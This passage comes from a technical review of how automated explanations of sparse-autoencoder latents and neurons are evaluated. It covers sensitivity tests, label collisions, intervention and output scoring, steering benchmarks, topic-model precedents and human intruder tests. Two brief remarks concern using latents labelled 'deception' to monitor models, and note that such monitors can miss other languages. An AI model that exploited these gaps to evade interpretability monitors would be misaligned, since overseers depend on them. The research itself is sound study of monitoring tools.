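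The results partly reflect this choice of reward. Han and colleagues define generative accuracy as the share of generated texts that activate the latent at more than half of the highest activation in its top ten examples. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy was 46% for *SAEExplainer*, 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SAEExplainer* led on this measure in all six layers tested. On another measure, how well the explanations identify activating inputs, it led in five layers, but in two of those by less than half a percentage point.

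### Testing a latent without an explanation

When a text written from an explanation fails to activate the latent, the problem may lie in the explanation or in the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by generating texts without an explanation. A language model reads 15 activating examples and writes ten similar texts, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of those texts that activate it. Adding an automatic label to the instructions made the texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

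Most latents did well, but some with high scores did not. In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents studied had an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

The writing model does not seem to have caused these failures. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. Tian and colleagues conclude that the latents fail to respond to relevant text. The latents may instead follow narrower rules that neither people nor the language model can recognise from 15 short examples. In either case, a careful reader would write an explanation that predicts activations that do not occur.

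Larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Those with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87, although autointerpretability scores in SAEBench generally rose with dictionary size. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the examples were shortened, which removed about half of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

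All of these tests still depend on a generative model to choose the inputs. If asked for texts about animals, the model may write mostly about dogs and cats, and a latent for pets would then pass with the explanation "animals". *FADE* also relies on a language model to rate natural passages, and the choice of model affects the ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated unrelated to the explanation, but on only 45% of those it rated partly related. *FADE* also warns of language bias. When a latent represents English text about a concept, a model may mention only the concept in its explanation, but if the text is in another language, it may mention the language too.

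### The same content in other words and scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether latents whose labels describe content stay active when the form of the text changes. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so a program can change the alphabet without changing the language, wording or meaning.

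Karne chose latents of Gemma 3 27B whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders", and that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which one of these latents was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
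|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

English and Russian have an advantage because latents were selected only if they were active in both. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, and in layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic, which would fit the order of the columns, but did not test this directly.

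The misses may have more to do with the latents than with the wording of their labels, since the miss rates were practically the same when Karne included latents whose labels describe surface form. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, and a related latent may have been active where the first one was not. Still, someone who uses a latent labelled "deception" to monitor a model needs to know which languages it works in, and the label does not include that information.

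### One label, many latents

A label can also mislead by naming a concept when the latent responds to part of a word. Among the coffee latents that Ronge and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1 8B, one in layer 18 fits its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It is active on "coffee", "espresso" and the corresponding words in German and Japanese. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Most passages with that token are probably about coffee, so the label could still do well in an ordinary test. Similarly, a latent labelled as responding to "Morocco" is active on "morsel" and "morals".

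Five latents in layer 18 have labels about coffee. The labels mention related experiences, cafés, cultural significance and other drinks. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label and measured all five latents on every list. By their figures, the matching latent had the highest relative activation on only two of the five lists. They conclude that the labels are a poor guide to the differences between the latents. They chose their examples by hand, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

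McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted shared labels among 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study of circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. Some of the experts' notes mention details that the labels leave out, for example that a latent is active in algebra or in scientific contexts.

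McCann measures how much a label says about which latent it belongs to. If *N* is the number of latents and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number with label *a*, the information in bits is

$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose four of eight latents share a label and the other four each have their own. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. Half of the time, the label leaves four candidates, and choosing among them takes another 2 bits. The labels therefore supply 2 bits on average and leave out 1. For the 722 latents, full identification takes 9.5 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

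A detection score doesn't show whether a label distinguishes a latent from similar ones, since "plural nouns" can correctly predict the activations of many latents. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which compares a latent with its neighbours, the latents active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, the test uses pairs of texts, one that activates the original latent but not the neighbour and one that does the reverse. A scorer reads the label and rates how likely each text is to activate the original latent. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that does activate it gets the higher rating.

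Suppose the "coff" latent's neighbour is a latent for coffee as a drink. A text about a coffin activates only the "coff" latent, and a text about espresso activates only the coffee latent. A scorer given the label "references to coffee" for the "coff" latent would wrongly choose the espresso text, while one given "the letters 'coff'" would correctly choose the coffin text. A label that fits both texts equally well would score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test needs 32 comparisons per latent. McCann has not yet applied this test to any labels.

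McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of latents that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This takes almost no computation, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding an uninformative word to each label.

The figures may not carry over to other dictionaries. The 15 most common labels in the set all concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts were describing an unusually narrow group of latents. McCann expects more collisions among labels written by language models, but those labels are usually longer, so exact duplicates may be rarer. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents across Llama's layers with labels that mention coffee, but only three of those labels were identical, so counting exact duplicates would miss most of the overlap.

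Latents in different layers can reasonably share a label. If a model uses the fact that a noun is plural to choose a verb several words later, we would expect many layers to carry that information. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so it is normal for each to have a separate latent for plural nouns, and the layer number already distinguishes them. McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless for this reason, but the 9.5 bits include the information needed to distinguish the layers and even the two models.

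Differences in layer can't explain all the shared labels, however. The 101 latents for plural nouns come from only 18 places in the two models, an average of between five and six per place. Ten latents labeled "she" all come from a single place. Two latents in the same dictionary with the same label are either near-duplicates or differ in a way the label omits, and the discrimination score would be most useful for telling these cases apart.

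## Does a good explanation also predict what the feature does to the model's output?

An explanation written from activating examples describes when a latent is active, but may not describe how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but makes the model more likely to produce words about war. The explanation "business competition" predicts the latent's activations well, but someone who amplified the latent to get text about business would get text about war instead. Only the two descriptions together suggest that the latent is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

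The two descriptions can differ because they concern different parts of the SAE. The encoder template **w**<sub>*i*</sub> and its offset determine when latent *i* is active. A researcher who steers the model with that latent doesn't use the template at all, but adds the decoder direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number α sets the strength. The effect on the output depends on **d**<sub>*i*</sub> and on how the later layers process it. Activating examples give only indirect evidence about either of these.

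### Swapping the values of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran the first systematic test of both kinds of prediction, using GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They began with activations, testing 300 neurons drawn at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 on simulation. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and judged whether other text that activated the neuron also fit it. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about Philadelphia.

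Testing a neuron's effect on the output requires a task whose answer depends on the concept the neuron is thought to represent. Suppose that concept is years, and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers record the neuron's value while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then put that value into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron does represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

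Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected, so they swapped groups of neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by GPT-4's explanations and scores, and swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

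Neurons may be the wrong units to explain, but that would account for only part of the result. When the researchers ranked the same neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept's tokens, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% on this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. This ranking had an advantage because it used the same tokens as the test. Still, it shows that activations can help find the neurons with large effects, and that GPT-4's explanations left out much of this information.

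### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a causal test for SAE latents, which works as follows:

1. They collect 40 passages that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first token where it is active.
2. On ten of the passages, they amplify the latent at the last token and record which next tokens become more likely. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads these lists and describes what the latent promotes. If "4" and "10" become more likely after "Given 4x is less than 10", for instance, the description might be "numbers".
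3. On the other 30, the subject model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified.
4. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers record how probable it finds the explanation as the next words.

The score is the average gain in log probability:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid t')-\log p(z\mid t)\right]$$

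Here *z* is the explanation, *t*′ is the text written with the latent amplified, and *t* is the normal text. If the explanation "numbers" has a probability of 0.02 after *t*′ and 0.005 after *t*, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39.

Any latent's effect would be easy to describe if the researchers amplified the latent until the model repeated one word. They therefore compare latents at equal intervention strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

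One control used an SAE with 131,072 random directions, and the other shuffled the explanations among the latents. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the real latents with their own explanations scored higher than either control, especially under stronger interventions. The random directions had no describable effect even in late layers. This is good evidence that the trained SAE's directions are special in some way, but not that the model normally uses them to produce those effects. Every test used the same trained model, so the results also can't show whether the score would differ for a random network.

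Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. A latent's fuzzing score is for an explanation written from its activating examples, while its intervention score is for a different explanation, written from its effects. The correlation therefore shows that some latents are easier to describe by their inputs and others by their outputs. It doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores predict effects badly. For example, one latent makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its explanation from activating examples scored only 0.6 on detection.

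### Explanations written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues directly tested whether an ordinary explanation predicts a latent's effects on the model's output. They had the subject model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while they held the latent at each of two positive and two negative values, which gave 12 texts. They did the same for two other latents chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the explanation and all three sets of texts, and tried to pick the set that matched the explanation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

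They also wrote explanations from the output side in two ways. Vocabulary projection multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix **W**<sub>*U*</sub>, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{W}_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The method gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. It skips all the layers between the latent and this step, and its explanations predicted effects less well for latents in early layers. The other method, token change, amplifies the latent on 32 random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

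The table shows how often the explanations passed two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the explanation and five unrelated ones, and the explanation passes if the first group activates the latent more on average. The output test is the choice among three sets.

| Source of the explanation | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
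|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three combined | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

Ordinary explanations predict effects only slightly better than chance. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed, a success rate of 50% means it recognised the effect for about a quarter of the latents, and 44% means about a sixth. In these SAEs, explanations written from the output did little or no better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found clearer gains elsewhere, including in SAEs for Gemma 2, and combining the methods usually worked best.

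They also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, using only explanations that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output explanation named a broader concept. In another 23% the explanations described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Someone who knows only one description of a latent can therefore be misled, even when its activations and effects are both easy to describe.

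Explanations from the output side have a practical advantage for dead latents, which have no activating examples. For each of 1,850 latents listed as dead, the researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts based on these explanations and the underlying tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feedforward blocks. Most successes came from a prompt with a single word after the beginning-of-text marker, so they may reveal little about when the latent would be active in ordinary writing.

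### Putting the explanations back into the model

If explanations captured everything important about a set of latents, the model would still work with activations computed from those explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced its feedforward block with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active on each token.

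Llama 3 8B read each latent's explanation and a passage, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. The ratings were far too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the distribution of each latent's real activations. They kept the 32 highest values, decoded them, put the result back into Pythia and measured how much its prediction error rose.

Even with its real activations, the transcoder raised Pythia's error to the level of a version trained on only 25% of the text. With all the activations predicted from explanations, the error matched that of a version trained on 10–15%. Replacing the block's output with zeros raised the error about as much, so the explanations were hardly more useful than predicting that no latent is ever active. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

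The main reason was false positives. Even if the scorer correctly classified 99% of the inactive latents, it would still wrongly predict that about 330 were active on every token, ten times the number that really are. It actually classified roughly 80% correctly, which means about 6,500 false positives per token. An explanation that gave the right answer for 80% of both active and inactive passages would score a respectable 0.80 on a balanced detection test, but it would produce too many false positives to be useful here.

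The detection scores still contain some information about which explanations are usable, since replacing the latents with the highest scores did less damage than replacing random ones. With a more exact rescaling, the rewritten model also did better than the one with zeros. Llama 3 8B is a weak scorer by current standards, and a stronger one might do better, but testing every latent on 10,000 passages takes about 330 million predictions.

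This test keeps the decoder directions in place, so it measures the consequences of wrong activations rather than whether anyone could predict a latent's effect. Its advantage is that it weights errors by how much they harm the model's predictions.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole dictionaries, using 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity, trained on three models. The interpretability score is the detection accuracy from SAEBench. To measure steering, the researchers amplify a latent while the model answers instructions. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

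The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, but fell to −0.22 and −0.05 at the two densest settings, and neither of these two correlations is clearly different from zero.

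Average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17. Selecting the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token raised them to between 0.29 and 0.40. The paper reports a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, and concludes that interpretability and utility are unrelated among the selected latents. This correlation doesn't show how interpretability relates to steering quality after selection, because an SAE that steered badly at first has more room to improve.

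Studies of individual latents have found larger gaps. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search a dictionary for latents that represent a given concept. Several agents found latents whose activations separated the test texts almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered the model reliably. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the measured effects of steering with coefficients estimated without intervening. For the latents with the largest coefficients, which a researcher would naturally pick, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the size of the effect. The coefficients also had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

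*Steering LLMs?* (2026) is more favourable to SAEs, reporting much better steering than an earlier benchmark had found. Dropping the step that checked each latent's effect on the output made little difference, which the paper describes as surprising, since a correlation does not guarantee an effect. Evidence from activations may therefore be enough in some set-ups, but it is not yet clear which ones. A latent's effect can also change with the prompt, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. An explanation of a latent's effect would therefore have to specify which prompts it applies to.

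### Labelled concepts as a partial answer key

Two of the measures in SAEBench use concepts that people have already labelled instead of explanations. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues take 35 yes/no tasks, such as identifying a profession from a biography or the language of a document, from five datasets. For each task, they pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the label. They then train a simple classifier on 4,000 texts to predict the label from that latent alone, and test it on 1,000 new texts.

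The labels don't depend on the explainer or the scorer, but using them as an answer key assumes that the subject model represents the concept, that it divides the concept roughly as the dataset does, and that a single latent should match it. The chosen latent may also respond to something that merely accompanies the label. A latent for the word "she", for example, could do well at recognising nurses in biographies. To avoid a similar problem with licence notices, Karvonen and colleagues removed the first 150 characters of each computer program. With one latent per task, the test covers at most 35 of the thousands of latents in a dictionary, and it shows only that the information is present, since it doesn't involve altering the model.

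The causal editing test with Paris and Tokyo comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which alters the model's activations. Its dataset contains facts about five kinds of things, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, continent and language. A method's score is the average of "cause", its success at changing the chosen attribute, and "isolation", its success at preserving the others, so making no edit scores 50%. On Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 48.6% on new entities, slightly worse than no edit, perhaps partly because its reconstruction was imperfect. The best method, which learned from examples of the desired answers, scored 60.1%.

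Huang and colleagues chose the SAE's latents with a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues instead used 7,000 examples to learn which latents to swap to do well on both cause and isolation. Neither version uses the latents' explanations. A high score means that the dictionary contains latents that can change one fact without changing the others, regardless of how they are labelled.

RAVEL also gives higher scores for separating attributes that the model itself may not separate. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If the model stores such attributes together, an SAE that describes the model faithfully should get a low score.

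### Who reads the effect?

The effect of altering a latent comes from the subject model, as the activations do. But in intervention scoring, the output test and the steering benchmark, a language model still judges whether the resulting text matches the explanation, so errors it shares with the explainer can still affect the score. For example, if both mistake formal prose for legal prose, the judge will pick the right set of texts for a wrong explanation.

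Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their judge with three graduate students on 100 latents, and the judge passed a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. This makes it less likely that the judge was simply bad at reading the texts. It is weaker evidence against a misunderstanding shared by the judge and the students, because they were choosing among sets of texts from different latents, and a roughly correct explanation can be enough to pick the right set.

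RAVEL, the swaps in GPT-2 XL and the replacement test need no such reader, because they compare the output with a known answer or measure prediction error. This limits the questions they can answer. A swap can test whether a neuron encodes the year, but there is no single right answer for how text should change when a latent for irony becomes more active.

A latent can also be useful without being understandable, since a direction may reliably change the model's behaviour even if no one can say when it is active. Conversely, a latent with a perfectly accurate explanation may have no effect on the output because later layers don't use it. Poor steering is therefore not evidence against an explanation that only describes when a latent is active. Someone monitoring a model for signs of deception mainly needs an accurate explanation of this kind, but someone who wants to suppress the deception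 also has to test how the latent affects the output.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) suggests a way to grade explanations of effects without a judge. The researchers swap activations between factual prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome, and record whether the subject model's most likely answer changes. They then train language models to predict that outcome, using data in which half the swaps change the answer. The untrained versions mostly guessed, and training improved all of them. Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the effects of swaps in Qwen3-8B itself. Similarity between explainer and subject doesn't bias the grading, because each prediction is checked against the swap's actual effect.

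## Can human judgement serve as the standard?

Language models write and grade most explanations of latents, but the explanations are meant for people to understand and use. Paulo and Belrose therefore call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability, and accept a language model as a judge only if its judgements correlate strongly with people's. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also relies on human judgement, based on an argument from philosophy. Many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, so the paper measures whether people can interpret a representation instead of defining what makes one interpretable.

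Human judgement is a good standard for claims that a person can make sense of a latent. If attentive readers can't tell a latent's activating passages from other text, they don't understand the latent, whatever score a language model gives it. But human judgement doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct, because people can be wrong about where the latent is active.

### The precedent of topic models

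Researchers faced a similar problem with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One topic found in *New York Times* articles included "play", "film", "movie" and "theater". *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that no one has a gold-standard list of the topics in a collection. Researchers had mostly judged the models by how well they predicted unseen documents and assumed the topics were meaningful.

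Chang and colleagues tested this assumption with a task called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". They can only guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. One low-scoring topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder.

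In a companion task, people read the title and opening of a document and picked which of four topics did not belong to it. On both tasks, the type of model that usually predicted unseen documents best had the worst human scores. Chang and colleagues suggested that someone might build a computational substitute for the human judges.

The substitute that caught on was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures whether two words occur near each other more often than chance would predict:

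$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word *i*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both words. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur together in 0.5%, the NPMI is log 50 divided by log 200, or 0.74. If the words occur independently, the NPMI is 0. NPMI had correlated with human judgements of the older topic models, and developers stopped collecting those judgements.

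*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim on people. Hoyle and colleagues then compared one older model with two neural ones, using at least 15 people per topic because they calculated that the eight in the 2009 study were too few. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but they gave the older model's topics higher ratings. The correlations between automated and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the measure, the task and the text used for counting words. Even with the best automated measure, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in the human scores.

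One reason is that NPMI rewards obscure topics. The winning model produced one with "conning", "turrets", "boilers" and "amidships", words that occur together but that many people don't know. Neural topic models can also draw on word vectors that encode much the same co-occurrence statistics as NPMI, so they can score well without giving readers clearer topics. SAE researchers run a similar risk if they check a score against human judgements on one type of SAE and then use it to develop new types, because the score may stop tracking what people understand.

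The human tests had faults too. A topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker" makes sense to anyone who knows that the *New York Times* prints property listings, but only 23% of people found its intruder.

Language models have since proved better substitutes than NPMI. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), people read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, wrote a label, and rated how well seven more documents fitted it. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This result means less when the annotators disagree with each other, because their disagreement makes the test easier to pass. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement about fit was 0.55 to 0.71 for topics from Wikipedia, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for topics from summaries of US legislation.

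### Forced choice in vision networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also used human tests to study vision networks. They showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then asked them which of two further images activates the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

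People were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and the smallest of the nine. Ordinary photographs also helped people more than artificial images optimised to activate a unit, although researchers had long used the artificial images to explain what units respond to.

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which people chose between two images, one among the most activating in the dataset and one among the least. Accuracy fell steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images. Human scores therefore depend on the choice of test items, just as detection and simulation scores do.

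### The intruder task for latents

Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder task to SAE latents. Each question has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Markers surround the active tokens in the four passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The reader has to find the intruder without seeing an explanation of the latent. If the latent responds to words for round things, the marked words might be "round", "circular", "rounded", "circular" and "lobbyists".

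In one test using 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It rose to 78% on the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. People could therefore recognise, without an explanation, what many of these latents respond to.

The human judges were the researchers. They knew how latents tend to behave and could learn about a latent from earlier questions, although they shuffled the questions to limit this. People without that experience might well score below 65%.

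Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions about each of the same latents. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores but were generally lower. Paulo and Belrose welcome the lower scores, because they suggest that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. That comparison is rough, since each latent had only three to five questions.

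The next table gives the Pearson correlations between judges on the 56 latents.

| | Human | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | – | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.89 | – | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | – |

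(A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 27% of its answers right and correlated at 0.65 or less with every other judge.)

The four models' scores correlate at 0.88 with each other on average, and at 0.81 with the human scores. The shorter human tests could account for most of this gap, so it may not be another case of models sharing errors that people don't make. The human scores rest on 10 to 20 questions per latent and the models' scores on 100, so chance affects the human scores more. If the latents' true accuracies averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and were the same for people and models, a human score from 15 questions would correlate at about 0.91 with a model's score from 100, while two models' scores would correlate at about 0.97.

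Human intruder scores correlated less well with the usual autointerpretability scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of this mismatch is expected, because a latent that people recognise easily can still have a bad explanation. But a correlation of 0.50 makes the detection score a weak guide to whether people would understand a latent from its examples.

The intruder task can also show whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In one variant, all five passages activate the latent, and the task is to find the one that does so at a different strength. If every latent simply marked the presence of one property, no one could do better than the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong one among four weak ones only 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most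 of the latents are not simple on-off detectors of a single property.

### Crowdsourced tests of explanations

The intruder task tests latents, not explanations. Tests of explanations that use only the most activating images measure only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a whole dataset to calculate the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation on an image and whether the image shows the concept.

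Checking one explanation of one neuron by human judgement requires people to say whether the concept appears in each of 50,000 images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, received six cents for every 15 images, so three opinions on every image would cost $600. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to test 1,000 explanations, which would cost $600,000 at that rate.

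Judging a random sample takes less work, but most concepts are rare. If lizards appear in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 will contain no lizard about nine times out of ten. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to estimate where the concept appears. They then favoured images for which both this estimate and the neuron's activation were far from average. An image that is 100 times as likely to be sampled counts one-hundredth as much, so the result remains correct on average. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

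The other difficulty is that workers make mistakes. On neurons with clear concepts such as lizards, 13% of their answers were wrong. That would be tolerable for a common concept, but not for a rare one. If a concept appeared in 100 of 10,000 images, workers at that error rate would correctly say "yes" to 87 of those and wrongly say "yes" to 1,287 of the others, so about 94% of their positive answers would be wrong.

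Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by using Bayes' rule to combine the answers for each image. If *a* of *m* workers say that the concept is present, η is the error rate, and π is the probability of the concept before anyone has answered, the probability afterwards is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}+(1-\pi)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

Two positive answers raise a prior probability of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a prior of 50% to 98%. Oikarinen and colleagues got the best results by taking the prior for each image from SigLIP, which cut the number of answers they needed by another factor of about five.

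Using the two methods together, the study cost $720. Random sampling and ordinary averaging would have cost an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy, and getting three opinions on every image would have cost about $600,000.

The $720 paid for two workers to judge 90 images for each explanation. The study compared five methods of explaining neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the average correlations, first with a prior of 1% for every image and then with SigLIP's estimates.

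| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, 1% prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and was the only method that fitted its explanations to the whole range of activations, not mainly the highest. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use large language models, did not beat the simpler methods overall. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two methods' explanations were often too specific because they were based on the strongest activations, and that their quality varied more from neuron to neuron. They add that such methods might do better on SAE latents.

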